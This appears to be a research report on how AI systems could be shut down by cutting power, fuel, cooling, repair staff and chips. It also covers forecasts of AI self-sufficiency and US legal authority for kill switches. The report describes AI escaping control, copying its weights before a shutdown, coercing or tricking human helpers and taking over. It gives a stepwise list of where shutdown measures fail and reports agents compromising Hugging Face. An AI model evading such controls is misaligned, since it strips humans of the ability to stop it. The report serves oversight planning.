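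A sudden mass disconnection also disturbs the grid for other users. Power stations briefly produce too much power, so frequency and voltage rise. After the July 2026 accident, PJM needed nine minutes to bring the imbalance back within its limits. Wharton's presentation gives maximum loads of about 4,250 MW and 2,190 MW for the two main data-centre clusters in Northern Virginia. Cutting off both at their peaks would remove about 1.7 times as much load as the July accident did. With advance notice, operators could turn power stations down first and disconnect the sites in stages, which would be safer but slower.

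### Diesel and gas

In the summer of 2026, the US government was ready to use data centres' generators to prevent blackouts. On 30 June, ahead of a heatwave, the Department of Energy authorised PJM to order backup generators at data centres and other large sites to run as a last resort before cutting off ordinary customers. Owners had to comply if PJM called on them. The department then extended the order to 7 July (Department of Energy, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026). According to the department's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), conditions on the evening of 2 July "nearly compelled" PJM to use the generators. The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that backup generators did run in February 2026, when the department issued emergency orders for a cold spell in Florida.

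The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Period of Hot Weather* (2026) estimates that the United States has more than 35,000 MW of unused backup generation. This is about nine times the load that left the grid in Virginia, although some of it belongs to factories and other businesses. The orders show that officials expect data centres to be able to leave the grid on instruction. But they were meant to keep the computers running while freeing grid power for others. Ordering data centres to shut the computers down would raise separate legal questions.

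Data centres are commonly designed to store enough fuel to run their generators at full load for a day or two, after which lorries have to bring more. A diesel generator burns roughly 0.3 litres per kilowatt-hour, so a 100 MW data centre needs about 30,000 litres an hour, close to a full tanker load. Supplying all 3,800 MW that left the grid in July 2026 would take about 900 tankers a day. Nobody could hide deliveries on that scale, and police could turn the lorries back at the gate. Cutting grid power and blocking fuel deliveries should therefore stop a large diesel-backed site within days.

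It would do much less against the eight-chip server described earlier, which draws around 10 kilowatts and so needs about 72 litres of diesel a day. One person could bring that in a car.

A data centre with its own gas-fired power plant may not need the grid. It can run for as long as its pipeline delivers gas, but unless it has another fuel in reserve, its turbines stop soon after the gas does. To shut it down, the authorities would need to cut off its gas as well as any grid power. Closing a valve that serves only the data centre would leave other customers supplied, but shutting a whole pipeline would also cut off homes and power stations. The Department of Energy's July order exempted backup generators at gas pipelines, along with those at hospitals and water works, which indicates how much else depends on the gas.

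### Cooling

Almost all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. In a hall with 1 MW of servers and 1,000 cubic metres of air, warming the air (about 1.2 tonnes) by one degree Celsius takes 1.2 million joules, which the servers give off in 1.2 seconds. If cooling stopped and the air absorbed all the heat, it would be 20 degrees hotter in under half a minute. In a real hall, the walls and equipment absorb much of the heat, and many sites have a reserve of chilled water. Ten tonnes of water would warm by one degree every 42 seconds, or ten degrees in seven minutes. Chips slow down as they heat up and eventually switch themselves off to avoid damage.

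Losing cooling would therefore stop a data centre much faster than losing the grid. But the pumps and chillers can run on the same backup generators as the servers, so a grid cut doesn't disable them. Someone would have to shut them down at the site or through its control system. If the chips shut down in an orderly way as they overheated, they would survive, and the operator could restart them once cooling returned.

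### A site that lost its generators as well

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Cyber Security News' *AWS Middle East (UAE) Region Hit by Drone Strikes, 109 Services Disrupted* reports that after the impact started a fire in one of the Emirati buildings, the fire service shut off both its power supply and its generators. A grid cut alone would not have shut off the generators. More than 109 cloud services failed or deteriorated.

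Amazon divides each of its regions into zones, separate data centres that can take over from one another. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once, which defeated recovery plans that relied on moving work between zones. Bahrain had another disruption later in the month. On 30 April neither region could yet support customers' applications, and Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reported that full recovery could take nearly half a year.

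Much of the work done in these buildings could continue elsewhere while they stayed off for months. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) describes Amazon helping customers move to other regions, and Amazon suggested the United States, Europe and Asia Pacific. Customers without a remote backup had a much harder time. Some companies spent days moving these general cloud services, but a finished AI model can be easier to move. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy the trillion-weight model from the earlier example in 13 minutes. If a copy already exists abroad, the operator only has to find free chips to run it on.

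### Repair staff and spare parts

Large clusters handle many faults without human help. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days while Meta was running its Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual kind of AI chip). Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and software dealt with the rest. But software can only take a faulty server out of service and continue on a working one, so broken machines pile up until somebody repairs them.

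Even a machine with no permanent fault may need attention. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), Cui, Ranjan and colleagues studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, a computer with 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois. One GPU took 23 hours to recover from an error in its control processor because the server had to finish its other work and then reboot. One memory error persisted for 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it and so nobody reset the GPU.

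Without staff, a failure of power, cooling or networking would probably stop a whole site long before its chips wore out. Delta, a university computer, had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, none of them caused by GPU errors. Two were for maintenance, three came from networks, two from file systems and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply. The six unplanned outages average one every 143 days, and any of them could have been permanent if nobody had been there to restart the system. A large commercial site probably has more redundancy than Delta, so it might last longer.

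An unstaffed site might also fail sooner. If three voltage dips made it switch to its generators, it would run on them until the fuel ran out, even if the grid had recovered long before, because nobody would be there to reconnect it. A failed lightning arrester can cause such dips, so one such failure would be enough to stop the site within days, unless robots or remote operators could reconnect it.

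Losing staff would hurt training sooner than inference. In ordinary large-scale training, all the GPUs work in step, so one failure halts the whole job. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Meta engineers Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) expect a failure every 18 minutes with about 100,000 GPUs, and each recovery to take ten minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for useful work. Their new method raises that share to 80% by dividing the GPUs into groups that can carry on while a damaged group restarts. Copies of a finished model already run separately, so if one server fails, the copy on it stops and the others keep answering questions.

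Spare GPUs can keep an AI system at full capacity for a while after the supply of replacements stops. Cui and colleagues estimate that a large system would need 5–20% more GPU capacity than its work requires to keep running through failures. If an operator had that much spare capacity and lost 9% of its GPUs a year without replacing them, the system would fall below the capacity it needed after about six months to two years.

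### How fast chips wear out

The 9% figure comes from the Llama 3 run. Meta attributed 148 interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to faults in the GPUs' memory, 220 in all. (Meta's paper gives the 148 as 30.1% of the 419 interruptions, but it is 35.3%. The percentage appears to be the error, because the paper's counts add up to 419 while its percentages add up to only about 95%.) Dividing 220 by the run's 16,384 GPUs gives 1.34% in 54 days, a rate of 9.1% a year. If every fault destroyed a chip, nobody replaced any and the rate stayed constant, half the chips would be gone after ln 2 / 0.091 = 7.6 years.

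More recent data give both lower and higher rates. Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job with about 32,000 GPUs. GPUs and their memory caused 205 of the 678 classified interruptions. With eight GPUs per server, that comes to a rate of 3.2% per GPU a year. But their figure of one failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs brings the rate back to nearly 9% if the mix of faults is the same. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month on IBM's AI clusters, with many cases needing repair by the manufacturer.

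| Evidence | Losses if every fault were permanent | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 run, GPU and memory faults | 9.1% a year | 7.6 years |
| Llama 3 run, all GPU-related faults | 11.1% a year | 6.3 years |
| Meta's job with 32,000 GPUs | 3.2% a year | 22 years |
| Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs, same mix of faults | 8.8% a year | 7.9 years |
| IBM's clusters, all hardware failures | 2–5% a month | 1.2 to 2.9 years |

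Most of these estimates are probably too pessimistic, because a fault often leaves the chip usable. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In another study, with 256 GPUs, restarting resolved 73% of failures. If those shares held for Meta's GPU and memory faults, the 9.1% would fall to between 2.5% and 7%. Some of the remaining chips would need only a reset, not a replacement.

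Older machines also show no rapid wear. In the best-cooled part of Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, more than 95% of GPUs survived three years, and between just over 60% and more than 90% survived six, depending on their position. Google has also said that it runs eight-year-old AI chips at full load. Tom's Hardware drew wide attention to a shorter estimate, from an unnamed Google architect, that heavily used GPUs last one to three years. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced that estimate to an anonymous social media post and countered it with better evidence, including the Titan data.

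Titan's chips drew less power than today's, and newer chips have had more memory errors. *Leto* cites a study that found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU on Nvidia's H100 as on the older A100. Failures may also become more common as chips age, which a constant failure rate doesn't account for. But operators often retire working chips because newer ones do more computation with the same electricity. If no new chips were coming, operators would have good reason to keep the old ones.

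Chip failures alone would be a poor off-switch, because many copies of a model could keep running after half the chips had failed. The 16,384 GPUs in the Llama 3 run would fill 2,048 servers of eight. If half the GPUs failed at random and nobody moved the working ones between servers, about 36% of the servers, or about 740, would still have at least five working GPUs, enough for one copy of the trillion-weight model in the earlier example. At a constant GPU loss of 9.1% a year, the last such server would drop below five working GPUs after about 25 years. In practice, power supplies, pumps and networks would need repair long before then.

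### New chips and the helium shortage

An embargo on new chips would start to limit AI only as existing chips wore out or became outdated, and an embargo on a material used to make chips would take longer still. The war provided a partial example with helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers, among other things. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reported that strikes on Qatar's Ras Laffan complex on 28 February 2026 removed about 30% of the world's supply, and that chip factories were still weeks away from being affected.

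Ten weeks into the shortage, chipmakers had felt little effect, according to TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*. TSMC had several suppliers and large stocks, and it recycled 80–90% of the helium it used. A factory that recovers 80% has to replace only a fifth of what it uses, so a stock that would last one month without recycling lasts five, and at 90% it lasts ten. Fortune (2026) had given two more reasons to expect chipmakers to cope. Helium suppliers serve critical industries such as chipmaking and medicine first, and factories can afford to pay more because helium is a small part of a chip's cost.

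The shortage was a weak test of a deliberate embargo, because two thirds of the world's supply remained and nobody was trying to keep it from chipmakers. A complete cut-off would eventually halt chip production, which would limit AI's growth but leave existing systems running.

### Which losses stop operation

The times below assume that a site loses one input and has no substitute for it.

| Input lost | Time until the effect | Basis | Effect |
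|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power, with no backup | under a tenth of a second | voltage dips reported by NERC | stops operation |
| Cooling | seconds to minutes | heat calculation | stops operation |
| Batteries, if no generator starts | usually minutes | purpose described by NERC; common design | stops operation |
| Gas for an on-site power plant | usually minutes | no fuel stored on site | stops operation |
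| Diesel deliveries, during a grid cut | one or two days | common design | stops operation |
| Repair staff | days to months | manual reconnection (NERC); outages on Delta (Cui and colleagues) | stops training first, then whole sites |
| Spare machines | six months to two years | reserve of 5–20% (Cui and colleagues) | reduces capacity |
| New chips | about 7.6 years to lose half | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | stops growth, then slowly reduces capacity |

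Power and cooling are the only inputs whose loss reliably stops a data centre within days. The quickest way to stop one from outside the site is to cut the grid connection and any gas supply, then keep fuel lorries out. A site with diesel backup would still run for a day or two, long enough for an AI system with a working network connection to copy its weights elsewhere more than a hundred times. Stopping the site within minutes requires somebody who can also disable the generators, as the firefighters did in the Emirates.

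## Forecasts: when AI could do without human workers

Keeping fuel lorries and repair staff away from AI systems can stop them only while they depend on those deliveries and repairs. Informed people's estimates of how long that will be differ by decades.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls AI self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, the surviving AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely, starting with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they already had. To do so, they would have to repair the power supply, mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips and find new materials as the old sources ran out. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten, by early 2036.

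Cotra's definition covers what AI systems actually do as well as what they could do. If people still built and maintained all the power plants, an AI with the right skills might not have time to build replacement robots before the grid failed. She expects the gap between what AI could do and what it does to be short. AI companies, fabs and their suppliers have strong reasons to automate, and she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

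Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, expects a much longer wait. In a debate with Cotra, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at under 10%. His median was fifty years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it would never happen. He based this partly on experience with simpler machines. Six years earlier he had seen Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carry lunches at four miles an hour, and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee couldn't say exactly why, though he suspected repairs and thin profit margins.

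### Robot bodies and robot minds

Cotra and Lee agree that humanoid robots exist but aren't yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main obstacle is their software, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could quickly make existing robots much more useful.

Lee thinks robots' bodies fall short too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up with just enough force not to crush it, which is much harder for a robot than dancing. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the common reply that robots could make up for poor touch with other sensors, as driverless cars supplement cameras with lidar and radar. Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines, for example with bigger knobs.

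He was less flexible about durability. A human body can work for decades, while a robot isn't worth buying if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. Once production levels off, the number of working robots equals annual output multiplied by the average working life in years. Keeping 10 million robots at work takes 1 million new ones a year if each lasts ten years, but 20 million if each lasts six months.

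Tesla's experience supports both. In October 2026 the company began producing its Optimus robot in California, but Elon Musk postponed customer deliveries until late 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) lists hands, durability and AI as the reasons. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) adds that the hands need custom gears and that long-term reliability remains a problem. The robot has about 10,000 parts, and the scarcest part limits production.

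### Many more robots, little factory work

But output of humanoid robots is rising fast. Fortune (2026) cites a count of more than 13,000 shipped in 2025. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and expected more than 50,000 for the whole year. By the end of September, the year's total had passed 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). These totals are uncertain. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites one count of 19,100 worldwide and another of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone.

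Lee said that a rapid takeoff in numbers, even of unimpressive robots, would be a sign that he was wrong. By that test, the growth in 2026 is evidence against him. But he was imagining robots that could take over a lot of human work, and Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of the robots shipped so far went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Another 19% went to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports a different count, with over 70% in industrial and commercial use, a category that may include robots that greet shoppers.

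By Counterpoint's figures, about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in those six months. The Chinese maker UBTech told the Financial Times that its latest robots were 30–50% as productive as people, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes (*Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*, The Irish Times, 2026). If all 4,000 reached 50% and worked 20 hours a day against a person's eight, they would do the work of about 5,000 people, while Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people.

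A high success rate can also make a robot look more capable than it is. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes garment robots from Aitu that separate pieces of fabric correctly 97% of the time, for a single product category and fabric type. If a garment has 20 pieces, the chance of separating all of them without a mistake is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, so somebody has to stand by. Aitu's chief executive put the robots' efficiency at 20–30% of a human worker's, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), and the robots need different hands for different steps.

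Factories may not need humanoids for most of their automation. MERICS, a research institute that studies China, reports that China made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, compared with an annual output of 556,000 industrial robots, most of them fixed, single-purpose machines. Lee expects such machines to take over 95–99% of many jobs, with people carrying parts to them and repairing them. Production could then grow enormously but would still stop if the people left.

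Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, and the number of humanoid robots could grow fast enough to meet her deadline. IDC (2026), another market research firm, forecasts shipments of over 510,000 humanoids in 2030. From 50,000 in 2026, that is growth of about 79% a year. If that pace continued, total shipments would pass ten million in 2034. Even if each robot lasted only two years, about eight million would be working at the end of that year, because most would have been shipped in the previous two years. Sales figures don't show whether those robots could do the necessary work.

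### What chip workers know

In a thought experiment, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves all the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, even with billions of people available for manual work, because it would lack the thousands of workers in Taiwan who know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong otherwise.

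Cotra expects companies to train AI systems in chip factories. She also expects future systems to learn unfamiliar tasks faster, by reading textbooks and improving through trial and error. Her argument is strongest if AI can practise in working factories for years beforehand.

Such practice takes time. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing actual work inside organisations, which limits how fast it can improve. 潮新闻 gives the example of experienced chemical workers who can tell what is happening from a machine's noise and vibration. It also found that humanoid robots training at a car factory had gone back to the laboratory for adjustment before another round of training on the factory floor. This is evidence for a slower pace, but it doesn't show that robots will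 never learn the work, because each round also gives the developers data.

The two also disagreed about how profitable automating a fab would be. Lee asked whether workers limit production. Replacing them would save thousands of salaries, but the gain might be modest if the machines ran no faster. Cotra was thinking of new fabs, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make and there aren't enough trained workers to build up production elsewhere. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but suspected that the shortage was of expertise that is hard to teach, which robots wouldn't supply by themselves.

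Neither Lee nor Cotra had figures on how automated the leading fabs are. In modern fabs, overhead carriers already move wafers between machines in sealed containers, and Lee supposed that machines did most of the other routine work too, leaving people mainly to fix what breaks. If he is right, a fab's small workforce could make it seem closer to running without people than it is, because the remaining jobs are the hardest to automate. Humanoid.guide's *Ubtech and Unitree Financials Highlight China’s Humanoid Shift* reports that UBTech includes semiconductor fabrication among its humanoids' uses, but a company's list of deployments doesn't show how many workers the robots replaced. Cotra proposed that someone map the whole AI supply chain, starting with TSMC, and record what people and robots do at each stage.

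### Work in awkward places

Many of the people AI depends on work far from any chip factory. Lee mentioned miners, loggers and technicians who climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect fibre-optic cables. A robot might do 99% of such a job, but if a mine in Chile needs a person for the other 1%, that person has to be in Chile. Many of these tasks are also too small or unusual for anyone to earn much by automating them one at a time.

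Cotra therefore expects general-purpose robots to take them over together. She compares this with the history of software. Programmers first automated arithmetic and chess with specialised programs. Much later, AI systems learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time, because developers trained them on a very broad range of material.

One weakness of the comparison is that language models could learn from text people had already written, while robot developers have to produce much of their data. Reuters' *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* describes a centre in Liuzhou where trainers wear headsets and guide robots through tasks with handheld controllers. The centre depends on subsidies, and three staff members said it had no clear path to profit. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks repeatedly, as 易 reports. This may be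 cheaper if the robots last.

Cotra also sees a route that doesn't require humanoid robots. A very capable AI might direct laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee didn't rule this out, but he thought it could take decades, because engineers can build aeroplanes but still can't build a bird that lands on a branch. Robot sales aren't evidence for or against this route.

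### When a few willing people are enough

The off-switch could fail long before AI can survive without any people, because AI may first be able to manage with a small number who follow its instructions, like the workers with earpieces in Cotra's halfway stage. Lee thinks this stage would require far more workers than Cotra expects, but that it could arrive a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

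The number of workers an AI needs determines how many people have to refuse to work for it. If 99.99% of the world's roughly eight billion people refused, 800,000 would still be willing. An AI that needed 20 million workers would fail, but one that needed a thousand would have 800 willing people for every job. The AI's advantage would be smaller in practice because those people also have to be in the right places, which is Lee's point about the mine in Chile. But Cotra worries that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of workers, it could get by with a few people it had coerced or who had chosen to side with it.

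Police could find and detain a thousand people far more easily than 20 million, so a small workforce would give anyone trying to stop the AI one advantage. The off-switch would then depend on a government able and willing to use force, because ordinary workers could no longer stop the AI by staying at home. The AI might not need the thousand for long. Lee noted that an AI that needed so few workers could replace them with robots that broke down every week and keep repairing the robots.

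To defeat a strike, an AI would only have to outlast the strikers, not survive indefinitely. Chips that run for years without replacement would help it do so.

### From scraping by to production supremacy

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra has since divided the path to full automation into three milestones. A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines could produce something, however little, without any people. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the people. It reaches *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner can now only agree with the computer or make its play worse.

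The invented figures below show how output might change in a sector that produces 100 units when people and AI work together.

| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 2 | 40 |
| Parity | 35 | 30 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 10 |

People and machines can both be indispensable, so the share of output lost without people and the share lost without machines needn't add up to 100%. Farming would lose well over 90% of its output without tractors, and all of it without farmers. In Mohseni's model, adequacy is the point where independence, θ, first rises above zero, and supremacy lies beyond θ's maximum of 1.

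Cotra applies the scale to both AI research and AI production, which she defines as everything involved in making and running AI systems, including chips, fabs and power plants. She thinks research may already be close to adequacy and could reach supremacy within about five years. The resulting systems would need much less data to learn new skills, and automating production would then mainly require building enough robots and other machines for them to control.

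Production supremacy goes well beyond bare self-sufficiency. An AI industry at that stage would do better without human workers, so a strike would help it. Cotra argues that AI systems able to run production this well would also beat people at any physical task with a measurable result, including war. She argues that every country would by then rely on a fully automated military, and that AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to. Whether militaries become fully automated depends on governments' choices as well as on AI's abilities, but a government that kept human soldiers would have the weaker force.

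People could miss the earlier milestones. Nobody would hand a whole sector to AI systems that could only just keep it going, so AI could reach adequacy without anyone testing for it. Cotra also expects an ambiguous period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody knows whether AI could replace them. During that period, a plan to stop AI by withdrawing labour might fail the first time anyone tried it.

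### Could an AI start again from scrap?

All these milestones assume something like today's industry. Steven Byrnes thinks a sufficiently clever AI could survive with far less. In an online discussion of one of his essays, he imagined that everyone on Earth had died and left behind one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on one chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots would collect more chips and solar panels from houses and data centres, and each chip and panel would run another copy of the AI. The robots would also build more robots from spare parts and repair one another.

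A commenter objected that chips and robots depend on industrial civilisation and would stop working within weeks or months without it. Power stations would break down and the grid would collapse within days, the commenter said, leaving the AI no electricity to rebuild with. The commenter also argued that an AI that had wrecked the economy would have little computing power and few easily accessible resources. At one point, the commenter estimated that it would need at least 300 to 3,000 years to get robot production going properly.

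Byrnes replied that he had included solar panels so that the AI wouldn't need the grid. Panels can last 30 years, and he expected chips to last for decades if the AI kept them cool and dust-free. Many home solar systems switch off when the grid fails, but he thought a good electrical engineer could get around that with car batteries and wire. The commenter conceded that, on those assumptions, the AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though slowly and painfully.

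Power is a bigger constraint than the story suggests, but not a decisive one. The eight-chip server described earlier draws about 10 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. A 400-watt solar panel averages perhaps 80 watts over day and night, so each chip would need about 16 panels and some batteries. The trillion-weight model needs five chips, so it would take about 80 panels, which would fit on the roof of a large barn. Byrnes assumes a future AI that needs only about one chip to match a human's abilities.

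Byrnes also thinks the AI could make new chips with a much simpler industry than ours, which companies have designed to keep costs down. Electron-beam lithography, which draws a circuit with a narrow beam of electrons, can produce finer detail than EUV light, and he considers the machines vastly easier to build. But they are extremely slow, so he imagines millions of them in warehouses covering square kilometres, which no human business would pay for.

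A rough calculation suggests this part of his case is stronger than he claimed. A wafer 300 millimetres across contains about 7 × 10¹⁴ points 10 nanometres wide. At 100 million points a second, a beam takes 82 days to cover the wafer once. If a chip needs 50 such layers and a wafer holds 60 chips, one machine can make about five chips a year. An AI population with 100,000 chips that lost 9% of them a year would need 9,000 replacements annually. If every chip worked, making them would take about 1,700 machines, which would be a large factory but far short of millions of machines.

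Drawing the circuits is only one step, though. The AI would still need very pure silicon, dozens of chemicals, memory chips and machines to deposit and etch each layer, and Byrnes didn't show that all of these have similarly simple substitutes. His story also assumes that everyone is dead, so the AI has as long as its panels last, but living opponents could take the panels away. The commenter argued more broadly that an AI would have to rely on human industry for at least a year or so while it learned to replace it, and that this would give its opponents valuable time. Byrnes doubted that this reliance would protect anyone, since an AI could earn or steal money and get people to help by hiring, bribing, threatening or tricking them.

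### How far to trust the dates

Cotra's and Lee's median forecasts differ by at least forty years, but they agree on much of what will happen first. Both think that AI needs very many people today, and that it will be able to manage with fewer people long before it can manage with none. Informed judgement is more useful here for predicting the order of events than their dates.

These forecasts can change quickly. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster nearly doubled his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by 2028, and called his own guesses unstable. Cotra warns that when a milestone seems only a few years off, a different definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Neither she nor Lee has earlier cases of self-sufficient machines to check their judgement against.

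Waiting to see whether Cotra or Lee is right would take too long to be of much use. If Cotra's 50% chance were spread evenly over the ten years, self-sufficient AI would have about a 7% chance of arriving in any given year. A year without it would be 93% likely on her view and nearly certain on Lee's, so it would be only weak evidence for his. Even ten such years would favour his view by only about two to one.

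Better evidence would come from what both of them want to watch, such as how well robot hands work and how often robots need repair. Some of this evidence is hard to get. Tesla gave no production figure for Optimus in its October results, and manufacturers repeatedly turned down 潮新闻's requests to see their humanoids at work, most often saying the robots were back in the laboratory.

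## Legal studies and crisis exercises: who could order a shutdown

While AI systems still need the grid, diesel deliveries and repair staff, people can in principle stop them by withholding these things, but someone must have the authority to give the order. Colgan and colleagues examined whether American law gives anyone that authority. In a white paper published by the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University on 28 October 2026, they consider what would happen if the United States concluded tomorrow that an AI system had escaped its operator's control and that the only remedy left was to cut its electricity. They find that neither federal nor state officials could legally cut the power quickly.

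### What electricity law leaves out

Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules have no provision for quickly disconnecting an industrial site, or for dealing with a computing facility whose software endangers people thousands of miles away. Officials can act fast in emergencies the law covers, as the Department of Energy did before the June heatwave, but its order was meant to keep the computers running.

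If a company refused to stop its system, officials would have to seek a court order. They might eventually get one, but the system could copy itself elsewhere first, perhaps within minutes.

Even without legal authority, an engineer at a utility could still open the breaker, and Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles if civilisation seemed at risk. In a lesser emergency, the engineer and the utility have more reason to hesitate. If the warning was wrong, they would have cut off a paying customer, and perhaps everyone else in the building, without a clear law to protect them.

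### Six steps from monitoring to the grid

Colgan and colleagues put the possible responses to an out-of-control AI in order, with cutting grid power last because it is the least precise and most expensive.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the problem | developer, or the company using the model | nobody notices in time |
| 2. Disconnect the system from networks and cancel its logins voluntarily | developer, cloud provider | they don't know about all of its access |
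| 3. Shut down the model | developer | copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the building | data-centre operator | the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Compel others to cut the site's network connections | network carriers, internet exchanges, landlords of shared data centres | many companies have to act, under ill-suited or untested legal powers |
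| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | utility, grid operator, government | backup power keeps it running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

The table lists the government as an actor only at the bottom. Until then, a shutdown depends on private companies, which can act much faster than a court if they want to. OpenAI is trying to respond faster still. Axios reports that it overhauled its procedures after its agents compromised the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and that it aims to make shutdowns for severe problems fully automatic. Concern about lost revenue wouldn't delay an automatic shutdown, but OpenAI could stop only the copies it controls.

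Compelling others to cut a site's network connections can fail if even one connection is missed. Suppose a site has 12 connections and each company responsible has a 95% chance of cutting its own in time. If these chances are independent, the probability that all 12 are cut in time is 0.95¹², or about 54%.

Grid power matters only if the earlier steps fail, and Colgan and colleagues see four ways this could happen. The developer might be unable to act, or unwilling to for commercial or legal reasons. The system might have compromised the tools for controlling it. Or people might take too long to agree that they had lost control. These failures could easily occur together, because a capable AI might try to cause all of them. Estimates that treat the safeguards as independent, like the 54% above, would then be too optimistic.

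### When a power cut would be most wanted

Colgan and colleagues think cutting the power is unlikely to stop an AI that can move to new computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. If a person is misusing an AI, or an ordinary system has malfunctioned, officials can order the owner to act. They would most want to cut the power in a case between these extremes, where a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware they can identify and no developer can shut down the software.

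In the white paper's example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space at a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the resulting agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting payments presented as consulting fees. The firm's monitoring detects nothing wrong. The model's developer can't intervene, because the licence covers what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its servers.

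In this example, the most useful person is probably the data centre's landlord, who could switch off one tenant's servers and leave the rest running. Cutting grid power would affect every tenant, and the generators might then keep them all running for a day or two. But the landlord would be acting against a customer who sees no problem, perhaps on the word of officials who can't yet prove their case. A court order would settle the matter, but it would take time. Officials here lack a fast way to instruct the landlord, which would be more useful than any power over the grid.

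The example is invented, with details chosen so that each earlier safeguard would fail. It shows that such a gap is possible, but not how often one would occur.

### Different incidents, different switches

Industry already has many emergency shutdown systems, such as those that halt the process at a refinery or chemical plant when they identify hazardous conditions. *AI Kill Switches* (November 2026) examined what the equivalent for AI might be. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji wrote it with colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

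They describe several levels at which someone could intervene, from chips and buildings up to software and communications. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have technical control of the switch but may be neither the AI's developer nor its legal owner. Switches at the same level can differ greatly in how much they affect. A network company might block one address or cut the connections between many, and a data-centre operator might disconnect one chip or the whole building.

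The right switch depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial AI service, the company can block that person's address or account without affecting other customers. If an agent has escaped from its testing environment without the company knowing, several broader switches may be necessary, each with a different owner. Broader switches usually cause more disruption, so officials would need to know enough about the incident to justify using them.

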